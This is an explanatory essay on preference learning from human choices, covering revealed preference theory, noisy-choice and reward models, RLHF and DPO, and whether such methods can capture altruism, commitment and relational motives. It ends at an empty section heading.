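# Whether preferences learned from human choices capture relational and non-economic motives

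## How preferences are learned from choices

Preference learning means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists have done it with purchases since the late 1930s. Developers of AI systems do it with clicks, demonstrations of a task, and the judgments of raters who pick the better of two answers from a language model. Both start with choice data, a record of which option somebody took from those available, and produce a ranking of the options or a numerical score for each.

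People make many choices that have little to do with material gain. They tip more when a date is watching, sit through a friend's bad play, turn down a well-paid job because it would make them into someone they don't want to be, and buy a lottery ticket so they can daydream for a week. Whether a score fitted to choices can represent such motives, or only a narrower version of them, depends largely on how the score is fitted.

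### Choice, preference, utility and motive

A woman drinks coffee on most mornings, and tea on the morning of an important meeting. (Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses a two-day version of this case, which comes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma.)

An office worker drinks coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. Her choice is the observable act of taking one drink or the other. Her preference is an attitude, and she can have it without ever getting the chance to act on it. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If coffee on a quiet day gets 2 and tea on a quiet day gets 1, the function records her ranking correctly, and so would 200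 and 1. Her motive is what she wants from the drink, which is the taste on quiet days and steady nerves before a meeting. A colleague who switches to tea on meeting days because the boss drinks tea has a different motive but would make the same choices and get the same numbers.

Whether the woman looks consistent depends on how an observer describes the options. She keeps changing her mind if the options are "coffee" and "tea", but never does if they are "tea before a meeting" and "coffee on a relaxed day". According to Beck, Thoma argues that a consistent ranking may need descriptions this detailed. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room or build a shelter. A learner's description of an option consists of the features it receives, so it cannot detect a motive that depends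 on anything else.

Economists before the twentieth century mostly took "utility" to mean pleasure, and thought people preferred X to Y because X gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had a way to measure pleasure, and that economists should confine themselves to rankings. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen took this idea further, though they still thought of a preference as something in the mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to leave the mind out of the theory, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

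### Revealed preference and its consistency test

Samuelson proposed that if a buyer chooses basket x when she could have afforded basket y, she reveals a preference for x over y. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) trace how this idea developed in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Samuelson's weak axiom forbids direct reversals, so someone who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal one for y over x on another occasion. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the ban to reversals that run through a chain of other baskets. Both men assumed that economists could observe what a person would buy at every possible price. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to work with the small number of purchases that economists actually observe.

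*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the modern statement, which uses a weak and a strict relation. A basket x is revealed preferred to y if the person bought x when y cost no more than x, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less. The purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if no chain of these relations with at least one strict link leads from a basket back to itself.

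For example, two shoppers, Ana and Ben, each spend 10 dollars a week on hot drinks. In week 1, a coffee costs 1 dollar and a tea costs 2. In week 2, the prices swap.

| | Bought in week 1 | Bought in week 2 | Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 coffees, 1 tea | 4 coffees, 2 teas | 8 dollars | 17 dollars |
| Ben | 2 coffees, 4 teas | 4 coffees, 2 teas | 8 dollars | 8 dollars |

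In week 1 Ana spent 10 dollars on her basket when she could have bought her week 2 basket for 8, so she strictly prefers the week 1 basket. In week 2 the week 1 basket would have cost 17 dollars, which she couldn't afford, so not buying it is no evidence about her preference. Her purchases are therefore consistent. Ben bought mostly tea when tea was expensive and mostly coffee when coffee was expensive. In each week he could have bought the other week's basket and kept 2 dollars, so his choices reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other, which is inconsistent. If more drinks are always better, no way of scoring baskets can make both of his purchases the highest-scoring ones he could afford.

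Afriat's theorem is that this kind of contradiction is the only obstacle. If a set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, concave utility function, always rising when the basket grows, under which every purchase was the best one available. The proof includes a recipe, and for Ana it can yield this function of coffees *c* and teas *t*:

$$U(c,t) = \min(c + 2t,\; 2c + t - 2)$$

Her baskets score 10 in week 1 and 8 in week 2, each the highest score among the baskets she could afford that week. Many other functions would fit her two purchases equally well. The requirement that more be better matters because without it, a function that gives every basket the same score would fit any purchases, including Ben's.

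People pass tests like this more often than they would by choosing at random, but far from always. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) offered schoolchildren and undergraduates 11 lists of baskets containing bags of chips and boxes of juice. Each participant got to keep one of the baskets they had picked. Of the 7-year-olds, 26 percent made no inconsistent choices, compared with 62 percent of the 11-year-olds, 65 percent of the undergraduates and 2 percent for simulated random choice. The researchers had first tried the experiment on economics graduate students and faculty, but could not use them as a benchmark because they knew the theory. These participants said afterwards that they had mainly wanted to avoid an embarrassing violation, and most picked baskets at the extreme ends of the lists because they knew this would guarantee a pass.

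In that anecdote, the choices of participants who kept to the extreme ends satisfied GARP, so a utility function over chips and juice fits those choices perfectly. But it is the wrong function, because these participants mainly wanted to look rational, and the consistency of their choices doesn't reveal that motive. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* makes the same criticism with Sen's example of a guest who leaves the last apple on the table because others are present.

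Beck distinguishes three things called revealed preference theory. The first is the research programme just described, which set out to eliminate utility but ended up producing tools for constructing it. The second is the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, not self-reports or findings from psychology. The third is the claim that preferences are just patterns of choice. Most philosophers of economics reject this third claim, partly because choices also depend on beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, inferring a preference for wasabi will lead to bad predictions about what Sam eats next. How many economists hold the third claim is disputed. Beck finds it widespread among them, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, most do not follow Samuelson that far.

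The designers of a preference-learning system do not need to take a position on what preferences are. Whatever they believe, an algorithm that receives only choice data has no other evidence of people's preferences.

### The noisy-choice model

GARP is unforgiving. One careless purchase can break it, and a rater who compares hundreds of pairs of answers will be careless now and then. AI researchers therefore use a model in which better options are more likely to win, without being certain to. If options A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person chooses A is

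$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In the version for any number of options, the chance of choosing each one is proportional to the exponential of its score. AI researchers call this version Boltzmann rationality because the same expression appears in the physics of gases.

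If the coffee drinker chooses coffee on 75 percent of mornings, the odds of coffee over tea are 3 to 1. Dividing the formula for coffee by the one for tea gives $\exp(r_{\text{coffee}} - r_{\text{tea}}) = 3$, so the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A 90 percent rate would give a difference of about 2.2, and an even split would give zero. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.1 and 0 make the same predictions as 51.1 and 50. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates who will win and the absolute level is set by convention.

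The figure of 1.1 depends on assumptions about error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a "rationality parameter" that multiplies the scores. At zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows without limit she always takes the best option. Choice rates determine only the product of the parameter and the scores, so a strong preference with many errors can produce the same choice rates as a weak preference with few. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time. Under that assumption, a 75 percent choice rate means that she picks A in about 78 percent of the cases where she is not answering at random, and the difference in scores is 1.25.

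The model also assumes that the odds of choosing coffee over tea stay at 3 to 1 whatever else is on the menu, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This may be roughly right for hot drinks, but it is a strong assumption for the guest, whose decision to take an apple depends on whether there is another one.

Choices that a model treats as noise may reflect a real preference. Suppose the coffee drinker has a meeting every fourth morning and drinks tea that day to keep her nerves steady. A learner given only the names of the drinks finds that she chooses coffee 75 percent of the time, fits a difference of 1.1, and treats the tea as error. A learner that also had her calendar could predict every choice, and would not mistake her wish for steady nerves for error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the related objection that people depart from the best option in systematic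 ways, such as reacting to how a question is framed and weighing losses more heavily than gains, which a model of random errors cannot represent.

### How AI systems use the model

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the model to find a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores what happens at each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies this function, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts with a candidate function, calculates the total reward each course of action would bring, and converts those totals into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. It then adjusts the candidate to make the observed behaviour more probable.

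Suppose that on three days out of four the coffee drinker walks past a café near her office to one eight minutes farther away that sells the same coffee at the same price. To fit these choices, the model must score the farther trip 1.1 higher than the nearer one. If walking time is the only feature in the model, the best fit gives each minute a value of about *plus* 0.14, and a system that acted on this reward would send her to the farthest café in town. But she might choose the second café because it belongs to her brother. If the model also included ownership, the fit could attribute the 1.1 difference to that instead, though these choices alone would not require it.

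People can recognize good performance of some tasks that they can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a robot with a very non-human body. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor could choose either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score each clip so that the choice formula matched the contractors' picks. Meanwhile, a second network learned by reinforcement to produce behaviour that scored well, and its new attempts supplied the next clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough for the backflip. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that the target is the same hidden reward that inverse reinforcement learning looks for. The evidence is now what people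 pick when asked, rather than what they do. If a contractor declined to compare two clips, the researchers left that pair out of the data, which matters for motives that people refuse to weigh against others.

Language models get much the same treatment, under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They have it write two answers to each of many prompts, and raters mark the one they prefer. A reward model then learns from these pairs by minimizing

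$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

averaged over the data. Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winning and losing answers, and $\sigma$ is the choice formula rewritten as a function of the difference between them. If the reward model puts the winner ahead by 1.1, it had given the rater's pick a probability of 75 percent, and the penalty is 0.29. If it puts the winner behind by 1.1, the penalty is 1.39, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. Finally, reinforcement learning tunes the language model to write answers that score highly, minus a charge for drifting away from the model it started as. A coefficient called $\beta$ sets the size of the charge.

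Training a reliable reward model is hard, and a bad one can spoil everything downstream, which is the reason that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives for wanting to skip the step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does skip it. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the language model $\pi$ that best trades reward against drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has the form

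$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can run backwards, from the model to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The choice formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels. This leaves a choice probability written entirely in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the raters' picks, with the same loss as before and no reward model.

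If a starting model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and raters pick A 75 percent of the time, a model that fits those picks exactly gives A three times as often as B when $\beta$ is 1, and nine times as often when $\beta$ is 0.5. The score difference between the answers is 1.1 in both cases. The answers' relative likelihood now represents this difference, instead of a separate network, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

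For the question of motives, the choice between DPO and a separate reward model matters less than one might expect, because both methods, like inverse reinforcement learning, fit a score that would have generated the choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states the common assumption that an unobservable "ground-truth" reward function lies behind the recorded preferences. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that this assumption takes a lot for granted. Costs come from control engineering, where they are physical and measurable. Rewards come from psychology and are a convenience for the algorithm. Preferences belong to people, shift over time, and are not obviously a single number. Lambert thinks that treating the three as interchangeable made the optimization tractable but also led to many of the biases in preference data.

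### Four motives and three questions

Four kinds of motive are the hardest for preference learning to handle. Social esteem is the good opinion of others, which people want for itself or for what it brings. A relational good, such as friendship, exists only between particular people and depends on their attitudes to each other. An identity motive is the wish to act as a certain kind of person, or a member of a certain group, would. An imagined good is something a person anticipates, believes in or pictures, and values as such whether or not she ever obtains it.

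Each motive raises the question of whether it can be written into a utility function at all. Her visit to her brother's café seems easy to represent by adding a feature for who owns the café and giving it a value of 1.1. It is harder to represent if part of the visit's value, to her or her brother, comes from her not trading it off against eight minutes of walking.

The identification question is whether choice data can distinguish one motive from others that would produce the same choices. A woman who chooses her brother's café on three visits in four may do so out of affection, out of habit, or so that her family will think well of her, and the record of her choices would be the same in each case.

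The authority question remains even when the first two questions have good answers. Suppose a system has correctly learned that she goes because she would feel guilty if she didn't. It can then predict her choices as well as anyone could, but how often she chooses to go can't settle whether the system should plan her mornings around that guilt.

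## Whether choice models assume that people are selfish

Economists have mostly assumed that people care only about what they get for themselves. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wrote that almost all economic models of their day made this assumption. Readers might therefore conclude that a method borrowed from economists can find only self-interest in people's choices, even when other motives are present.

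The theory does not require people to be selfish, although those who used it habitually assumed they were. Afriat's theorem applies to baskets of any goods. One good could be dollars for Ana and the other dollars for a stranger. If Ana's choices satisfy GARP, the utility function that fits them may value the stranger's dollars as highly as her own. The only requirement that restricts motives is that more is better, which rules out spite because a spiteful person counts the stranger's extra dollar as a loss.

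### Giving at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people's generosity is consistent in this sense. They used the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides money with another who has no say. Each dollar given away ordinarily costs the dictator a dollar, but Andreoni and Miller varied this price. For example, a subject might have 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if she kept it or 2 points to an anonymous fellow subject if she gave it away, with each point worth 10 cents. The 176 subjects, volunteers from economics courses, each made 8 or 11 of these decisions, knowing that the experimenters would pick one at random and pay it out.

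A giver can fail the test the same way Ben did with his hot drinks. Suppose she passes 50 of her 60 tokens when a token is worth 2 points to her and 1 to the other person, but only 10 when it is worth 1 to her and 2 to the other. She gets 20 points and the other person gets 50 in the first case, and she gets 50 and the other person gets 20 in the second. In each case she could have produced the result of the other case with 15 tokens left over, so no utility function that rises with both people's points fits her choices.

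Few subjects chose inconsistently. Eighteen broke at least one of the revealed preference axioms, but for most, a tiny change to their choices would have removed the contradiction. Only three had violations that would survive shrinking their budgets by 5 percent. Simulated subjects who chose at random broke the axioms 78 percent of the time with 8 decisions and 95 percent with 11. A dictator who always keeps everything passes automatically, so Andreoni and Miller also simulated subjects by drawing each decision from those that real subjects had made. These broke the axioms 76 percent of the time with 8 decisions and 86 percent with 11, which suggests that the real subjects passed because each was individually consistent.

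They were consistent about different things. The choices of 43 percent of them matched one of three simple functions exactly. Here is what each function implies for a dictator with 40 tokens, where *s* is her own payoff and *o* the other person's:

| Utility function | Subjects who matched it | Token worth 3 points held, 1 passed | Token worth 1 point held, 3 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* (own payoff only) | 40 | holds 40: 120 points to 0 | holds 40: 40 points to 0 |
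| min(*s*, *o*) (equal payoffs) | 25 | holds 10: 30 points each | holds 30: 30 points each |
| *s* + *o* (largest total) | 11 | holds 40: 120 points to 0 | passes 40: 0 points to 120 |

If the researchers had offered only the first set of prices, the subjects who wanted the largest total would have looked exactly like the selfish ones.

The last 34 subjects also did a task that could reveal spite. The experimenters fixed how the points were divided, and the subject chose the value of a point, from 0 to 10 cents. If the subject had 10 points and the other person had 130, choosing 10 cents would give the subject 1 dollar and the other person 13. Choosing a lower value would give both of them less. Eight subjects chose lower values, mostly when they had fewer points than the other person. Four of the eight made choices that still fit a well-behaved preference ranking once Andreoni and Miller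 dropped the requirement that more money be better. The other four made choices that fit no such ranking.

So a utility function can represent altruism, and some spite too, at least when economics students divide small sums with strangers they will never identify. Andreoni and Miller knew that giving changes with anonymity, the sex of the other player and the wording of the decision, and concluded that theories may have to include such factors as well as the final division of the money. Their functions also don't explain why people give. The same function, min(*s*, *o*), describes an equal split whether the motive is fairness, guilt or a wish to look good to an audience.

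### A dislike of being ahead

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a single formula for everybody, with two numbers that differ from person to person. If player *i* receives $x_i$ and the other player receives $x_j$, her utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is how much she minds each dollar she is behind, and $\beta$ is how much she minds each dollar she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also kept $\beta$ between 0 and 1, because someone with a $\beta$ of 1 would be prepared to throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which they found very implausible.

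Suppose a dictator has 10 dollars and gives away $g$. As long as $g$ is no more than 5, she is ahead by $10 - 2g$, and her utility is

$$U = (10 - g) - \beta(10 - 2g) = 10(1 - \beta) + (2\beta - 1)\,g$$

Every dollar the dictator gives costs her one dollar and shrinks her lead by two, so giving raises her utility only if $2\beta$ is more than 1. If $\beta$ is above one half, she gives 5 dollars and stops there, because giving more would put her behind. If $\beta$ is below one half, she gives nothing. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, her utility is 4 if she keeps all 10 dollars and 5 if she splits them equally. With a $\beta$ of 0.25, the utilities are 7.5 and 5. A dictator with a $\beta$ of exactly one half is indifferent between all the amounts from 0 to 5, so only she might give 2 or 3 dollars.

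In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 20 percent gave half, and 60 percent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the data refute their prediction. They fix this by assuming that each further dollar of a person's lead over the other player bothers them more than the last. For example, if the penalty is 0.05 times the square of the lead, a dictator with 10 dollars keeps 7.50 and gives 2.50, which leaves her with a lead of 5 dollars.

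The repaired Fehr-Schmidt formula still doesn't account for the eleven subjects in the bottom row of the table. When tokens were worth three times as much to the other person, these subjects passed all 40 and would have finished 12 dollars behind. Nobody who follows the original or repaired formula would do that, because going past an equal split costs her money and puts her behind.

The formula still helps explain how fair-minded people can look selfish. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Responders often reject low offers, even though this costs them money. But if several responders compete for the same offer, rejecting it achieves nothing, because someone else will accept it and the proposer will still come out ahead. Fehr and Schmidt show that a single responder who doesn't mind being behind is enough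 to drive the responders' share to zero, however much the others mind. In an experiment with five competing responders, 71 percent of the players were accepting an offer of zero by the final period.

This gives the charge of selfishness some support, but the fault lies in the data. A learner that had seen only the competitive game, and took each acceptance as a simple choice between some money and none, would infer that these people don't care about fairness. It would then wrongly predict what they did when they faced a proposer alone. Revealed preference theory started with purchases in markets, where a fair-minded buyer often has just as little power to change who gets what.

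### Concern for other drivers

Roboticists have tried to infer regard for others from behaviour on the road. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person weighs her own outcomes against someone else's. They wrote it as an angle $\varphi$ in the driver's utility function:

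$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

At 0 degrees the driver cares only about her own reward, at 45 she gives both rewards equal weight, and at 90 she cares only about the other driver's. At minus 45 she is competitive and wants to do better than the other driver. If slowing down to let the other driver merge lowers her reward by 2 points and raises the other driver's by 5, she will slow down at any angle above about 22 degrees.

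The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 to learn what drivers find rewarding, such as comfort, progress and distance from other cars. They then calculated how a driver with each possible angle would have moved, and chose the angle whose predicted path was closest to the real one. They report that this cut the error in predicting drivers' paths by 25 percent over 92 merges, compared with a baseline that treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. A model in which drivers respond to each other but care only about themselves is a more relevant comparison for selfishness. With the baseline's error set to 1, the selfish model's error was 0.947 and the error with estimated angles was 0.753, so allowing for concern about others reduced the selfish model's error by about a fifth.

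It is less clear whether the angle measures concern. About a third of that improvement came from letting a driver's angle change during a merge. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues illustrate, the driver in the main lane starts out egoistic, becomes more prosocial a few seconds later as she drops back to open a gap, and is egoistic again once the other car is in. People's regard for strangers probably doesn't change this quickly. She may have dropped back because she saw that the other car would come in regardless. Merging drivers were also estimated to be more competitive than non-merging drivers, but anyone on a ramp that is about to end has good reason to push in.

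*The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) credits Schwarting and colleagues with bringing the measure into robotics, where researchers still use it. *SocialTraj* (2025), for example, describes a system that infers each driver's angle by inverse reinforcement learning to predict where the car will go. In *SocialDriveGen*, Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that one angle mixes up different motives. The cosine and sine of an angle can't both be small, so the scale can't represent a reckless driver who cares little about anyone's safety, including her own, and she gets the same score as a selfish driver. They also point out that drivers in earlier models cared about another driver's entire reward, including where he was trying to go, which other people on the road usually can't see. They generate simulated traffic with a function in which a driver cares only about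 the other's safety, comfort and orderly driving. In both cases, the researchers had to decide what concern for others consists of before they could measure it.

### Sen's rational fools

If a utility function can include concern for others, critics of choice models need an objection other than that the models assume selfishness. Amartya Sen offered one in his essay "Rational Fools" (1977).

Sen started by observing that economists use a single preference ranking to describe what a person chooses, to measure how well off she is, and to sum up what she thinks should be done. The first two uses can be made to agree by defining her interest as whatever she chooses. Egoists and altruists then both count as maximizing their own utility, but only because of that definition.

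He then separated two ways of caring about other people. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern is *sympathy*. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is *commitment*. A person who acts on sympathy makes herself better off by helping, so Sen regarded sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, and it poses no problem for the single ranking. The clearest case of commitment is an act that a person chooses although she believes that another available act would leave her better off. (Sen also counted acts that do happen to be best for her, if she would have done them anyway.)

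Sen's next premise was that people do act on commitment, which he thought affected how hard they work and whether they contribute to public goods. If he was right, the ranking that predicts their choices sometimes puts an option above another that would be better for them, so it can't also be a ranking of their welfare. An observer can't tell from the choices alone when this has happened. Sen called the paper "Rational Fools" because he thought someone with one all-purpose ranking, who doesn't distinguish between what she wants, what is good for her and what she ought to do, would be a kind of fool.

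He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this is unfair. When asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one, and the second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. The reply would be sound if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend with the large one. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners. An AI system that had only watched him choose would have recorded a preference for small apples and might have kept giving them to him.

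### Preference as a ranking of everything

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, grants that people sometimes sacrifice their own welfare, but denies that they act against their preferences when they do. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he defines a preference as a "total comparative evaluation", a ranking of options based on everything the person thinks relevant. If a woman gives up a holiday to nurse a neighbour because she thinks it her duty, then she prefers nursing to the holiday, all things considered. On this account, sympathy and commitment are among the reasons that people weigh in forming their preferences.

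Hausman's account explains choices easily, using only preferences, beliefs and the available options. But it also means that satisfying someone's preferences is not the same as making her better off. Hausman thinks that preferences are good evidence about welfare only when people have their own interests in mind, know the relevant facts and judge them well. A learner could rank nursing and the holiday as the woman does without learning which would be better for her. This gap between preference and welfare is most of what Sen wanted economists to admit, and his remaining disagreement with Hausman is largely about how to use the word "preference".

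Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the economists' practice on other grounds in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). They argue that a utility function summarizes choices, and that an economist who uses one makes no claim about what people think or feel. She doesn't need to know whether a donor gives for pleasure or from duty, because the difference affects her predictions only if it leads to different choices, which she can observe. This position is reasonable for predicting how a tax will change donations. It is much less useful for building a system that chooses on the donor's behalf, because the system has to produce outcomes that the donor never chose, and the two motives may call for different outcomes.

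*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) defends revealed preference against the objection that choices depend on beliefs, as in the example of Sam and the wasabi. Thoma concedes that economists must refer to the mind to say which options a person is choosing between, but argues that they need not refer to it for anything else. On this view, Sam chose "a spoonful of what looks like avocado", and Sam's preference for it can still be a pattern in behaviour. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), Thoma adds that even when a consistent ranking fits someone's choices, it is usually implausible that the person has a matching ranking in mind, because that would take too much mental processing and assuming it explains little.

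Another objection is that if a preference is only a pattern of choices, using it to explain those choices is circular. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can bring many separate facts under one pattern without identifying a cause. Beck opposes such attempts to revive revealed preference theory.

Thoma's concession matters most for preference learning. If an option may include what the person takes herself to be doing, then "taking the small apple when I could have had the large one" is a different option from "being left with the small apple", and the first boy's anger makes sense. But a record of who ate which apple doesn't contain that difference, so somebody has to add it to the option description.

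### The price of letting everything in

These replies defend choice models against the charge of selfishness by letting the utility function include anything. But this freedom can leave a model unable to predict even simple choices between hot drinks. Ben's purchases were inconsistent only because tea in week 1 counted as the same good as tea in week 2. An economist who treats them as different goods will never find his choices inconsistent, because he never faces the same goods twice. But she also can't predict what he will buy in week 3.

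To make predictions, an economist has to commit to a list of what people care about, and those predictions can fail. The Fehr-Schmidt formula failed to account for almost everyone who gives 2 dollars out of 10. In his lecture notes *Preferences for Altruism*, Andreoni observes that every model of fairness contains an assumption about what produces fairness, and that a carefully designed experiment can always contradict most of the models. Still, each failure taught economists something about how people give that they could not have learned from a function with a separate entry for every occasion.

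Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same criticism of the methods used to train AI systems. They call the flexibility of preference orderings "indiscriminate", since an ordering can represent values, addictions, passing fads and social pressure without distinguishing them. In their example, a person who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from other people. If the pressure comes from her father and he stops asking about her job, a score fitted to those choices can't be used to predict whether she will start leaving the office earlier.

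## Why the same choices fit different motives

Watching this woman for longer might not settle whether she is ambitious or giving in to her father. As long as he keeps asking about her job, either motive would keep her at the office until eight. AI researchers and economists have both proved versions of this result, and most of their proofs allow the observer unlimited data.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

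Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to describe every reward function that would make an observed behaviour the best available. There are usually many, and a function that gives zero for everything always qualifies because it makes all behaviours equally good. Afriat excluded such functions by requiring that more be better, but it isn't obvious what "more" would mean on a walk to a café.

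The noisy-choice model excludes the all-zero function, since someone who valued everything equally would choose at random, but different reward functions can still predict the same choices. Suppose the coffee drinker has to cross a bridge to reach her brother's café. One reward function gives her 10 points for reaching the café and nothing for anything else. Another gives her 6 points for crossing the bridge and 4 for reaching the café, and subtracts the 6 if she turns round without getting there. A walk to the café totals 10 under both functions and an abandoned walk totals 0, so no record of her walks could be evidence for one over the other. AI researchers call this way of moving points around potential-based reward shaping.

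Now her brother moves the café to the near side of the bridge, next to a bakery that is worth 5 points to her. The function with 10 points for the café predicts that she will still go there. The other function now gives only the 4 points for arriving, so it predicts that she will go to the bakery. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that a model can fit behaviour perfectly with the wrong rewards, and then mispredict what happens when circumstances change.

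Whether an ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the reward function is for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function would go unnoticed in each of several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons, and which would make no difference to each of several uses of the function. A kind of data is good enough for a use if the changes that go unnoticed in it make no difference to that use. A system that only predicts whether the woman will cross the bridge tomorrow can ignore whether she goes out of affection, out of habit or to please her family, but one that has to plan her mornings after her brother sells the café must distinguish between these motives.

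Even perfect information about the best behaviour does not identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for noisy choosers, the ambiguity can be resolved by observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. Following the woman after the café had moved would provide a second environment. But the rival motives have to lead to different behaviour in the new environment, and such an environment may not arise, for example if her father never stops asking about her job.

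### Preferences and mistakes

What people do depends on both their goals and how well they pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, sometimes badly. They prove that any reward function can be paired with some planner that would have produced the observed actions. If Sam eats wasabi, Sam may like it and be good at getting it, hate it but always fail to avoid it, or want nothing and eat by reflex.

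Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't rule out the last two explanations, though most people would dismiss them as far-fetched and scientists often act on this instinct by favouring the simplest explanation that fits. All three are about as simple as an explanation can be, because each needs little more than a description of what Sam does. A true account of a human being would include a long list of particular biases, so it is probably more complicated, and a rule that favours simplicity would reject it.

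The same problem arises when raters compare answers from a language model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds two things to the noisy-choice model: how closely the rater attends to the difference between the answers, and which answer she drifts towards when she isn't attending. Suppose she picks answer A over answer B 75 percent of the time. If she attends fully and has no drift, A's score is 1.1 higher than B's. If she attends half as closely, still with no drift, the gap would be 2.2. If she drifts strongly enough towards A, perhaps because it comes first on the screen, B could be the better answer. The paper proves that if there are no limits on the drift, any set of scores fits the comparisons, and that neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind would help.

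With a modest assumption, though, we can infer a lot from a person's choices. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) imagine a gambler who has just seen a coin land heads three times. She turns down a bet that pays 120 dollars on heads and 90 on tails, and takes one that pays 85 on heads and 120 on tails. With a fair coin, the bet she takes pays less on average. If a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that tails is now more likely than heads.

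Next she bets on fruit, again after three heads. She could have 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails, but she chooses 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails. An observer who assumed that she makes no mistakes might conclude that she likes having less fruit, but one who knows about her mistake can infer that she prefers oranges, because she chose to get them on tails, the side she expected to come up. That observer has learned both her error and her taste from only her choices and the assumption about dollars.

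### Motives missing from the option description

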